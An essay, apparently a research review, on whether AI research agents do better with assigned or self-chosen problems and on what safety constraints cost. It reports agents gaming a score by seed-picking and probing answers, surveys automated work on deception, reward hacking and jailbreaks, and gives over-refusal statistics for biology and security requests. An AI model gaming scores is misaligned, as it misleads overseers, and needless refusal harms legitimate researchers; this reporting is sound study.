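Quantum computers are known to be exponentially faster than ordinary ones on some problems whose input has a special structure. Aaronson and Andris Ambainis conjectured that for yes-or-no questions about random input, a quantum computer can't get by with exponentially fewer reads of the data, except perhaps on a small share of inputs. The reasoning goes like this:

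1. If a quantum algorithm reads the input $T$ times, its probability of answering "yes" is a polynomial $p$ in the input bits, of degree $d$ at most $2T$.
2. The conjecture is that if such a polynomial varies noticeably from input to input, at least one bit must matter noticeably: $\max_i \mathrm{Inf}_i(p) \ge (\mathrm{Var}(p)/d)^C$ for some constant $C$. Here $\mathrm{Var}(p)$ is the variance of $p$ over random inputs, and $\mathrm{Inf}_i(p)$ is the average squared change in $p$ when bit $i$ flips.
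3. An ordinary computer can then read the most influential bit, work out which bit matters most given that value, read that one, and so on. After a number of reads that is only polynomial in $T$, the probability hardly varies any more for most inputs, so the computer can estimate the answer without reading the rest.

Only Step 2 was still unproved. In early November the startup Physical Superintelligence proved it with a research system running a non-public Anthropic model, which found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The proof has a Lean certificate. In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026), Aaronson adds that human experts have read and understood it, which makes it much easier to build on than the Unique Games paper was when it came out.

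People had supplied this question too. The run was long enough that an agent free to drop the problem might have moved on to something easier on the second day.

### Anthropic's enzyme search

In September Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents, searching DNA databases for 21 hours, had found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, a bacterial defense against viruses that biologists have turned into a gene-editing tool. The search amounted to more than two years of work for a single agent. Assigning agents to search DNA databases chooses their area but leaves much open, because they still have to decide which of the many unfamiliar sequences deserve attention. Anthropic presented the discovery as largely Claude's own.

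Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed this. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) quotes Mestre calling the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic said that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them, according to The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

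Both sides could be right about what they know firsthand. Two groups searching the same public databases for systems like CRISPR may well find the same one without a leak. But the dispute makes the case nearly useless for comparing free agents with steered ones. It is another success for assigned problems if people pointed the agents at a particular kind of enzyme, but a success for letting agents choose within a given area if they picked the enzyme out of the databases themselves. The full instructions and the agents' records would settle most of this.

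The discovery's importance is also uncertain. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. If the Copenhagen team had already found the system, the agents may have contributed only a somewhat earlier announcement.

### A stock of good questions

These cases refute the strongest version of the argument against planning, that assigned problems produce only routine results. But we can't tell from them whether steering prevented other discoveries, because nobody gave the same models the same computing time and let them choose their own problems.

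The mathematical cases don't vindicate Bernal either, since Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing, but by far too little to be worth using. Some mathematicians didn't want the work done. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, and OpenAI's advisory group had asked AI companies to stop testing advanced problems on proprietary models. OpenAI carried on, and Aaronson defends anyone's right to try a published problem. OpenAI steered its model toward questions that mathematicians found interesting, and Polanyi might have disliked this less than Bernal's kind of steering.

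The agents also inherited those questions from generations of mathematicians, who mostly followed their own curiosity, dropped the dull problems and passed on the good ones. An agent that solves an assigned problem therefore uses up the results of earlier free research, much as the wartime penicillin program did. Suppose there are 4,000 good open problems, agents solve 400 a year, and people add 100. The stock runs out in about 13 years, and after that agents can solve only 100 a year, however capable they are. Solving problems also creates new ones, and at least one follow-up to the zeta result appeared within days, so the stock may last longer, but somebody will still have to work out which new problems are good.

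A bad choice of problem also costs unusually little in mathematics. If each attempt had needed a $100,000 laboratory test, the 3,628 problems on which OpenAI's model made no progress would have cost about $363 million. *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop* (Marcus, 2026) warns that the model might just exploit Lean and artificial training data in a field where checking is easy, "with no generality whatsoever". Marcus was wrong to add that nothing was known about the failure rate, since OpenAI had published the number of problems it tried. But his main warning is reasonable, and one disputed enzyme system isn't enough to answer it.

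None of these cases includes an agent posing an important new question that other researchers then took up. The closest example is the odd code in the Unique Games proof, which nobody had asked for, but the model invented it to answer Khot's question. It may also be too early to find such a case. Khot's conjecture became famous because other people spent years showing how much would follow from it, so an agent could have posed an equally good question this autumn that nobody has noticed yet.

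## Experiments that compare assigned and self-chosen directions

None of the discoveries in the previous section had a comparison group. Anthropic ran two experiments in 2026 that did, each comparing agents given a direction by people with agents that found their own. Two other studies looked at agents that wrote their own research questions and agents that worked on questions from unpublished papers. Suggesting where an agent should start either helped or made no difference, while fixed procedures and bans on methods seemed to do harm.

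### Nine agents with nine starting points

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April), Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. People may face a version of this problem if they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. The teacher had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion, and the student was trained to judge which of two chatbot answers was better.

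The agents tried to raise a score called "performance gap recovered" (PGR):

$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{s_{\text{student}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}{s_{\text{ceiling}} - s_{\text{teacher}}}$$

The ceiling is how well the student does when it trains on correct answers instead of the teacher's answers. Suppose the teacher judges 60% of cases correctly and the ceiling is 80%. A student that learns from the teacher and gets 75% right has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher and the ceiling, for a PGR of 0.75.

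Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a score of 0.23. The agents then reached 0.97 in five days, which took 800 hours of agent work in total and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace, could submit results for scoring any number of times, and shared findings and code with the others. The difference in scores isn't evidence about steering, because people had chosen the problem for both the researchers and the agents.

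The evidence about steering comes from a comparison between two teams of nine agents. Each agent in one team got its own vague starting point, while the other team got none. In Anthropic's two examples, one agent was to try tools for looking inside a model, and another was to think about giving some training data more weight. The team with starting points improved much faster and finished higher, but the other team still reached almost three times the human score, or a little under 0.69.

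Wen and colleagues also had Claude sort every idea into one of eleven families of method, and measured variety by entropy, as Audran-Reiss and colleagues had done for machine-learning competitions. Agents with starting points kept working across a wide range of families, while those without soon concentrated on a few, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own answers.

The starting points seem to have helped because they spread the agents out. The benefit didn't come from people guessing right about which approaches would work, since agents succeeded in many directions that the researchers had expected to fail. If the researchers had sent all nine agents in the direction they thought best, they might have missed these successes.

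The comparison included only one team of each kind. Nine agents that read one another's results and copy one another's code are closer to one observation than to nine, since one lucky idea can improve the whole team's results. The gap is large enough that some of it is probably real, but another pair of teams could easily produce a smaller one.

### Workflows and ready-made ideas

While developing the system, Wen and colleagues tried two tighter kinds of steering, and both made the agents do worse. One was a fixed workflow in which agents proposed ideas, made a plan, wrote the code, ran a quick test, trained in full, analyzed the results and repeated. Anthropic reports that this badly hurt the agents' progress. An idea often rests on an unchecked assumption, but agents following the workflow had to hurry through planning to full training anyway. Agents without a workflow tended to check the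 assumption with a small experiment first, and to train in full only if it held.

The other was a large pool of specific ideas Claude had written in advance. Many of these clustered around self-training, as did those of the agents without starting points. Others sounded sensible but didn't work, and agents committed to them used computing time they could have spent elsewhere.

Wen and colleagues report no figures for either finding and say they haven't confirmed them at full scale. Their workflow result also conflicts with Ha's reason for imposing a workflow, which was that agents left alone tend to pursue the nearest improvement. The task may explain the conflict, because an agent that can get a score at any time quickly finds out that an idea is bad and so has less need of an imposed workflow.

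The best way to organize a team also seems to vary by task. *AutoScientists* (2026) tested teams of agents that reorganize themselves as results come in. It reports that when the task was predicting how strongly substances bind to proteins in human blood, removing the agents' feedback on one another's work lowered the correlation between predictions and measurements from 0.873 to 0.714. On a task about communication between cells, the most damaging change was making the agents work independently. Letting teams reorganize mattered when the most productive direction shifted during the run, as Polanyi's jigsaw puzzle analogy would suggest.

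### A method that failed in production

A high PGR on one dataset didn't guarantee a generally useful method. The agents had worked only on chatbot answers, so the researchers tested two of the agents' methods on mathematics and programming. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, still double the human baseline. The second scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse at programming.

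Wen and colleagues then took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original experiment and tried it on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the margin of error. They suspect the signal they got from the larger model wasn't clear enough, because they had tried only one simple way of getting it to choose between answers. They also concluded that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and data they work with.

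This failure limits what the comparison between the two teams can show. Wen and colleagues tried only one method in production, so nobody knows whether ideas from agents with starting points transfer better or worse than those from agents without them. So far, the advantage of starting points has been found on only one score, for one pair of small models.

Some agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They retrained a model with many random seeds and kept the one that scored best, or worked out the correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking how the score changed. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected. Assigning an agent a score to improve risks this kind of cheating, even if the agent is free to choose its approach.

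### Thirty ideas from experienced researchers

In August, Chen, Wen and Kirchner tested a more specific kind of direction in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Each team of five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix one alignment failure in a small model, such as deception or sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For up to 48 hours, each agent proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, received a score and tried again.

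The score was the share of "headroom closed", or how far a method moved the model from its original score toward a perfect one. On a single test this is

$$c = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{1 - \text{original score}},$$

so a model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 has closed 75% of its headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of three to five tests. A method that closes 80%, 80% and 10% on three tests scores $(0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.1)^{1/3} = 0.4$, or 40%, whereas the ordinary average would be 57%. If the model doesn't improve at all on one of the tests, the overall score is zero. This stops an agent from doing well by fixing only the easiest part of the problem. (A separate check disqualified methods that damaged the model's general abilities.)

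Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from researchers' ideas, one idea per run, and another 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. The two groups performed about equally well. The ideas came from 28 researchers and covered seven alignment failures. The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, had each written a paper on at least one of the failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea.

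The agents' instructions were to carry out the human idea faithfully first and then try to improve it. They could add ideas from elsewhere, or switch to a different method if it clearly won after a fair try. A run could therefore count as guided even if the agents spent most of it on something else. In this experiment, suggesting an idea did little good or harm, but ordering the agents to keep using a mediocre one could have been much more damaging.

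The numbers for each failure were small:

| Alignment failure | Runs with a human idea | Runs without |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help) | 7 | 7 |
| Deception | 6 | 6 |
| Reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success) | 5 | 5 |
| Social bias | 4 | 4 |
| Sycophancy | 4 | 4 |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 3 | 3 |
| Power seeking | 1 | 1 |

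Suppose that results from runs on the same failure vary by chance with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. With 30 runs on each side, the difference between the averages has a standard error of $15\sqrt{2/30}$, or about 4 points, so the experiment could detect an effect of about 8 points. With four runs on each side, the standard error is about 11 points, and the experiment could detect only an effect of more than 20 points. Human ideas could therefore have helped with deception and hurt with social bias without the experiment detecting either effect.

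The ideas may have made so little difference partly because they resembled what the agents would have thought of anyway. All the agents, with or without a human idea, had read a survey of published methods. For deception, the best human idea and the best agent method both trained the model to give the same answer under pressure as without it. AI judges rated how surprising the ideas were on a 100-point scale. For sycophancy, they gave the human idea 36 and the agents' winning method 39. For power seeking, the scores were 41 and 42.

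Chen and colleagues paid the researchers $150 an hour, so one idea from them could cost $1,200. Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, or $960 for five agents over 48 hours, not counting the chips that trained the models. Asking for a human idea could therefore more than double that cost without a measurable benefit.

The result doesn't rule out useful guidance from experienced researchers, who wrote their proposals before seeing any results and could not revise them. A researcher who looked at the scores each evening and suggested what to try next might have helped more. Anthropic interprets the results as support for dividing the work so that agents identify promising methods and people refine them. Chen and colleagues note that researchers at leading AI companies might have had better ideas, given more time and resources.

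### Why varied starting points helped only in April

In the 30 guided runs, all five agents in a team got the same idea, so these runs didn't repeat the April comparison. A smaller August experiment on jailbreaks came closer to repeating it. Chen and colleagues ran three kinds of team seven times each: teams with no human idea, teams whose five agents all got the same one, and teams whose five agents each got a different one. The teams with no human idea finished slightly ahead, but the differences were within the margin of error.

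Varied ideas widened the search at first, when the entropy was 1.9 bits for teams with five ideas and 1.5 bits for teams with one. These values are equivalent to using about 3.7 and 2.8 families of method equally. The difference disappeared within about 20 attempts, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits, or 1.3 families. In April, by contrast, the agents with different starting points stayed spread out.

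The most likely explanation is that the April directions were vague and the August ideas were specific. An agent given a vague direction, such as reweighting data, can spend days finding new ways to pursue it. A complete plan leaves much less to explore, and once the agent has carried it out and seen another agent's method score higher, it has a good reason to switch. In the April development runs, specific ideas did worse than vague directions, which fits this explanation.

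The literature survey may also have mattered. Four other agents compiled it before the August search began, so even the unguided agents knew about many approaches. The April agents got code for existing methods, but Wen and colleagues don't mention a survey. In August tests on sycophancy without internet access, a single run with a survey closed 29.4% of the headroom, compared with 20.7% for a single run without one.

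Variety may have been less useful for these problems. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods agents proposed used a single published technique, and the scores still rose. Across all ten alignment failures in the August study, teams that explored more widely didn't do better. If one of the eight families of methods is the best, agents waste time by trying the other seven. Agents in the August study could also try well over 100 methods in most runs, so a poor start mattered less than it would have with only five tries.

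The April result could also be due to chance, since it comes from only one team of each kind. Testing both vague and specific starting points on the same problem, with several teams for each, would show which explanation is right. Until then, a director who can run only a few attempts should probably give agents different, loosely worded starting points, since this takes almost no effort and neither study found that it did harm.

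### Suggesting a method or banning the others

Chen and colleagues also tried restrictions that agents couldn't abandon. On sycophancy, agents free to use any training method closed 26.4% of the headroom. Agents that could only train the model to imitate example answers closed 6.0% with public data and 4.5% with whatever data they could construct. Allowing them one more technique, which trains the model to match the answer probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%.

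Each figure comes from one run, and repeated runs can differ a lot. But the drop from 26.4% to about 5% is much larger than any effect of the human suggestions. A plausible cause is that most of the unrestricted agents' methods used a technique that all three restricted groups had to do without. This resembles the Air Force's experience with narrowly specified technologies. People writing a restriction need to know which methods agents can do without, which may be impossible to know until agents have tried them.

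Unlike the bans, a novelty requirement did not lower the score. For sycophancy and power seeking, Chen and colleagues had an AI judge reject any proposal that was not surprising enough, and agents could resubmit without limit. The headroom closed rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In a separate audit with simulated conversations, the more novel method was much safer than the usual one on power seeking but less safe on sycophancy. These were again single runs, but they suggest that people can push agents away from familiar methods without lowering the score. The requirement excluded only the obvious methods, whereas the bans removed most of the useful ones.

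### One sentence about the area

Fujimura came closer to letting agents choose the problem. In this study, a person described the research area in a sentence or two. An agent then wrote a list of candidate questions, picked one, did the research on a laptop and wrote a paper. Fujimura revised the instructions over 13 development runs and recorded how the questions changed. Three of the runs show the range:

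| Run | Area in the instructions | Candidate questions | Chosen study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 001 | None | 2, both in mathematics | A birthday problem in which some birthdays are more common than others |
| 010 | Computer science | 15, of which 9 were about computer systems and none about society | How much work a computer can save by storing intermediate results |
| 011 | Any field, with a hint to use open data on problems in society | 15, of which 14 were about society | Simulated retesting of drinking water in which tests had found no PFAS, a group of long-lasting pollutants |

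When the agent was given no research area, it settled for a small exact calculation and finished in about 12 minutes, although it had three hours. In run 010, seven of the 15 candidate topics were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicates. The instructions had limited the agent's own storage and computing, and Fujimura thinks it took its topics from those limits. If so, the limits steered the agent accidentally, because nobody had meant them as a hint about what to study.

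Even naming the intended readers seemed to affect the choice of topics. When the instructions said the readers would be future AI research agents, 31 of the 37 candidates in two runs were about the behavior of language models or how to do research.

Fujimura calls these results observations because the runs weren't controlled tests. Run 011 used the same model as run 010, but its instructions also told the agent not to base topics on its own resource limits and named different readers. Either change could have moved the agent away from caches. Run 001 used another model and had no procedure for choosing a question. Fujimura also sorted the candidates personally and usually tried each version of the instructions only once. Most importantly for the question of free choice, the later runs never removed the field without adding the hint about society, so no run shows where the improved system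 would have gone by itself.

A shift from none to 14 of 15 still seems unlikely to be due to chance. Runs 009 and 010 had nearly the same instructions about the area and shared seven candidates, although neither agent could see the other's work. The safest reading is that some part of the new instructions changed the questions, and that the hint probably contributed most.

Fujimura then fixed the instructions, which now asked for new technologies applied to problems in society, and reported five consecutive runs. The agents wrote 77 candidate questions, all about society or the environment, but four of the five chosen studies used the same kind of satellite data. Outside AI reviewers placed most of the papers at or near conference workshop level. The agents could complete the studies they chose, but in 19 of 20 reviews, the reviewers thought the main answer was partly predictable from the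 study's design.

### Questions from two unpublished papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) studied the opposite case, in which people supplied the question and the agent had to find an approach. The questions were the central ones from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and access to graphics chips. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed what the agent wrote.

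The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled the programming and experiments without help, and their first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but they abandoned those hypotheses after small, weak tests. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other agent rejected six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a new one, although it had more than 100 hours left. It argued that the kind of detector it was supposed to find gave no advantage, which one reviewer called "a huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

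Both agents could see that AI reviewers kept finding serious faults in their drafts. They added caveats and narrowed their claims in response, and each finished with more than half of its model-use budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues had told them to spend longer exploring at the start, because agents in earlier trials had also rushed, but the instruction didn't help.

The study is small. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approaches. The agents also had to submit a paper and couldn't report failure instead, which may have encouraged the negative conclusion. A repeat of the second task with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, though that model used its whole budget in about two days. Stronger models have come out since.

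These failures can't show that assigned questions are bad for agents, because no comparison group chose its own questions. They do show that leaving the approach open isn't enough if the agent gives up its options within a few hours. *Autonomous Research for Open-Ended Problems* reports a similar tendency in an industrial project on searching telecom support tickets, where agents preferred local adjustments to redesigning the system. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) argues that an agent can't tell from a score which directions to abandon, and describes a system that consults a stored version of one researcher's taste when making such decisions.

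Comparing the two rejected papers with Fujimura's five completed ones is not a fair test of whether agents do better on questions they choose. AI reviewers judged Fujimura's papers, which mostly met the standard of a workshop, while human reviewers judged the other two by the standard of a top conference. The agents also ran on different models. Fujimura's agents had screened their questions for feasibility, so they could avoid the kind of question on which the other agents failed.

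### The choice that nobody tested

Neither Anthropic study tests whether agents make more discoveries when they choose their own problems, because people chose the problem and the score for every agent. The experiments varied the workflow or the approach, the latter through starting points, human ideas and banned methods. Even the April team without starting points had to raise the PGR. Fujimura's agents chose their own questions, but no comparison group worked on assigned ones. Tang and Yang's agents mostly kept the questions in their starting papers, and they only proposed ideas.

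A direct test could use three groups of 20 agents with the same model, field and budget:

1. Each agent in the first group chooses its own question.
2. Each agent in the second group works on a question chosen by a human expert.
3. Each agent in the third group works on a question chosen by an agent in the first group.

Experts would then rate the importance of the finished work without knowing which group it came from. The first and third groups have the same questions, so comparing their ratings would show whether it matters that an agent chose its own question. The second and third groups both work on assigned questions, so comparing them would show whether people or agents choose better ones. If the average ratings were 4, 6 and 4 out of 10, for example, that would mean being assigned a question does no harm and people choose better questions than agents do.

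Judging the results of such a test would be harder than paying for it. The nine April agents worked for about 89 hours each at $22 an hour, and running 60 agents for as long at that rate would cost about $117,000. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two papers because they found that a careful review takes an expert days, and this test would produce 60 papers.

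## What safety constraints cost in capability, and whether steering is similar

Safety constraints are easier to test than assigned problems, because developers can compare a model before and after safety training, or with a safeguard on and off. The measurements are fairly encouraging about these limits on how an agent behaves, but they support only a small part of the claim that limits on what it works on also do little harm.

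### Measuring an alignment tax

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces the idea of an alignment tax, or capability lost to safety training, to a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues. *SAVeR²* (2026) gives a formal definition for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If $J(\theta_0)$ is the model's reasoning score before safety training and $J(\theta)$ is its score afterwards, the change is

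$$\Delta = J(\theta) - J(\theta_0).$$

If $\Delta$ is negative, the tax is the size of the drop, so a model whose score drops from 80% to 77% has a tax of 3 points. Both scores have to come from the same model and the same test. Comparing a cautious company's model with a less cautious rival's wouldn't work, because those models would differ in many other ways.

The best-known early case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback in 2022. People preferred its answers, but the training made it worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing some of GPT-3's original training text into the feedback training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes a later study by Lin and colleagues, which found similar losses from training on human feedback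 and found that merging models was the best remedy of those tested.

### Reasoning models after refusal training

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured a much larger loss. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, on 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. Each refusal followed a short, fixed train of thought in one version of the training data, DirectRefusal, and long reasoning in the other, SafeChain. The table shows the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

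| Version of the model | Accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before it learned to reason | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After it learned to reason | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Then trained on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Then trained on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal made the model almost harmless, but the model lost 30.9 points and did worse on these tests than before it had learned to reason. SafeChain lowered the model's average score by only 7.1 points but improved safety about half as much. Its scores fell by 10, 7.1 and 4.2 points on the three tests, and the ten-point drop amounts to only three problems because that test has just 30.

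A larger drop in accuracy didn't always come with greater safety. When Huang and colleagues used SafeChain on another reasoning model, LIMO, its accuracy on the science test fell by 8.1 points and it gave slightly more harmful answers than before. A DeepSeek model lost only 1 point, perhaps because SafeChain's examples came from a related model.

Training a model on nothing but refusals, with hardly any thinking before them, is a crude way to make it safe, and it may simply teach the model to think less. Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tested whether the training method was to blame. They used the same DirectRefusal data but allowed the training to change much less of the model. A model stores its weights in large matrices, and ordinary training can change every number in them. Xue and Mirzasoleiman froze each matrix $W$ and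 trained only a small correction:

$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. For $r = 1$, a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000 has 25 million numbers, but its correction has only 10,000.

Even with $r = 1$, the three models they tested became about as safe as under full training, while their scores in mathematics, science and programming stayed close to the originals. A few scores fell slightly, and the smallest model's scores rose. They argue that refusing depends on only a few directions in a model's weights, while full training also changes many others that the model needs for reasoning. The method did not work on a model trained to follow instructions rather than to reason, and the three models were smaller than the one in the table. Still, most of the 30.9-point loss probably came from training that changed more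 of the model than it needed to. The *Comprehensive Survey* warns that some loss usually remains whatever the method.

### Passing a check on three benchmarks

In Anthropic's August study of agents that fix alignment failures, Chen and colleagues checked for this kind of loss by testing each trained model on MMLU (college-level knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and IFEval (following instructions). They disqualified a method if, on any of the three tests, the 95% confidence interval for the trained model's score lay entirely below the original model's.

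This rule catches large losses but can miss moderate ones. Suppose a test has 500 questions and the original model gets 70% right, with an interval of about 66% to 74%. A trained model that gets 62% right has an interval of about 58% to 66%. The intervals just overlap, so the method passes despite an 8-point loss, which is more than the average loss from SafeChain. The agents were also looking for the passing method with the best safety score. If safety and capability trade off, this goal favors methods that lose as much capability as the check allows.

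The check excluded some methods, including several that experienced human researchers had proposed. Those researchers worked on seven failures, and on only four of them had at least one idea that both passed the check and scored above zero for safety.

None of the three benchmarks tests programming, forming hypotheses or working on one project for days, the abilities a research agent needs most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may harm capabilities they didn't measure. In separate experiments on larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model refuse harmless requests more often. Such refusals can make a model useless to a toxicologist without lowering its score on a mathematics test.

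### Computing time and refusals

Some safeguards leave the model unchanged and use other programs to screen its conversations. This screening takes extra computing and blocks some harmless requests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reported both effects for Anthropic's system of this kind in January 2025. The system increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised refusals on Claude.ai by 0.38 percentage points.

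If each run needs 23.7% more computing, a fixed computing budget pays for about 19% fewer runs, or 808 instead of 1,000 ($1/1.237 \approx 0.808$). If discoveries fell in the same proportion, each one would have to be worth 1.237 times as much to make up for the loss. The loss is smaller when running the model is only part of a run's cost. If the model accounts for half the cost and laboratory tests for the other half, each run costs 11.9% more and the budget pays for 10.6% fewer runs.

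Anthropic has since reduced both costs a great deal. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing for the successor at roughly 1% if applied to Claude Opus 4.0 traffic, so a budget for 1,000 runs would still pay for 990. In a month of use on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests. (The paper on the successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reports a 40-fold reduction in computing cost, but that is relative to a more expensive design that Anthropic tried along the way, not to the 2025 system.)

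Other safeguards may still be expensive. *Exstill* (2026) reports that OpenAI monitors its Astra model for misaligned behavior whenever the model uses tools in public deployment, and that OpenAI calls the computing cost significant. Research agents use tools constantly, so monitoring them would probably cost more than monitoring a chatbot.

### Local losses behind a low average

A refusal rate of 0.05% can still matter to science because refusals are concentrated in a few fields. Sharma and colleagues found that their 2025 safeguard, designed to block information about chemical weapons, wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU and 26.05% of the graduate-level chemistry questions in GPQA, another test. If one request in 1,000 came from a research chemist, and a safeguard blocked 26% of those requests and nothing else, the overall refusal rate would be only 0.026%.

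The best recent evidence comes from biology. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 requests for help with protein design. Each set of three requests asked for the same kind of work on different proteins: a harmless human protein, one from a serious pathogen, and one from a toxin or an especially dangerous organism. The table shows how often some of the models refused requests involving the first and third kinds of protein.

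| Model | Harmless human protein | Toxin or most dangerous organism |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% |

Refusals of the harmless requests more than doubled from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7. The older model already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so the increase brought no gain on those requests. Refusals also depended on the task. Anthropic's models refused 10.1% of harmless requests to predict a protein's structure but 83.6% of harmless requests to design an enzyme, so the same safeguard would hinder a biologist who designs enzymes far more than one who only predicts structures.

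These models date from May or earlier, and newer ones have replaced most of them. *BioFirewall* (August 2026) tested how three Claude models responded to biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 37.6% of the harmless ones and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6%, although they refused similar shares of the toxins (82.8% and 76.4%). Most of Sonnet 5's extra refusals of harmless sequences were therefore not needed for caution. The third model, Claude Haiku 4.5, refused no harmless sequences but also no toxins, so its result is little evidence that it can tell them apart.

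Security researchers have a similar problem, since defending a computer system requires discussing attacks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 requests from participants in an authorized network-defense competition. Models refused 12.2% of them, and the most cautious model refused 19.5%. Models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* that bans on broad topics restrict legitimate defenders too much. They propose that developers weigh how much an answer helps attackers against how much it helps defenders.

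Refusals can disrupt an agent's work more than a chatbot user's, because one agent may make hundreds of requests in a row. Weidener and colleagues point out that a refusal at any step of an automated chain ends the whole chain. If a model refuses each step independently with probability $p$, the chance of completing $n$ steps is $(1-p)^n$. Over ten steps, a refusal rate of 3.8% leaves a 68% chance of finishing, and a rate of 33.3% leaves less than 2%. Even at a rate of 0.05%, an agent that makes 1,000 requests has a 39% chance of at least one refusal.

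Real refusals cluster by subject rather than occurring independently, so most agents will never get one, while an agent that designs enzymes may get them every day. An operator can also have an agent rephrase a refused request or pass it to another model, so that the refusal delays the work instead of stopping it.

Scientists can also switch models. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026) describes a September test in which a molecular biologist asked about a way of removing human cells from patient samples before sequencing the microbes in them. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds, but every other model answered. The biologist scored two open-weight models at 85% and the older Claude Opus 5 at 75%. The test had only one question and one judge, but the refusal did little to stop the research.

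### Why an assigned problem has no alignment tax

Funding studies suggest that direction can be costly. If an agent with safeguards does nearly as well as one without, someone might reply that agents simply cope with restrictions better than scientists do. But the two kinds of restriction affect different things. The expected worth of an agent's research is

$$V = \sum_q a_q s_q v_q,$$

where, for each question $q$, $a_q$ is the number of runs spent on it, $s_q$ is the chance that a run succeeds, and $v_q$ is the worth of an answer. An alignment tax is a fall in $s_q$, averaged over the questions in some test. Steering by problem changes $a_q$, the number of runs that go to each question.

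Assigning an agent a problem doesn't change its weights. In *SAVeR²*'s notation $\theta = \theta_0$, so $\Delta = 0$ however many discoveries the assignment prevents. A benchmark can't detect the loss either, because it gives the steered agent and the free agent the same questions. The loss comes from questions that the free agent would have asked and the steered agent never attempted, and nobody can put those on a test in advance.

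An invented example shows how much the two losses can differ. An agent has 100 runs and a 10% success rate in both mathematics and biology. A mathematics result is worth 1 unit and a biology result is worth 3.

| Case | Runs in mathematics | Runs in biology | Expected worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 50 | 50 | 20 |
| Safeguard that lowers every success rate from 10% to 9.8% | 50 | 50 | 19.6 |
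| Steering toward mathematics | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Steering toward biology | 0 | 100 | 30 |

The safeguard reduces capability by a small but measurable amount. Steering doesn't reduce capability, but it halves the value of the research, $V$, in one case and raises $V$ by half in the other. A safeguard usually can't raise $V$, because its benefit is the harm it prevents, which $V$ doesn't include.

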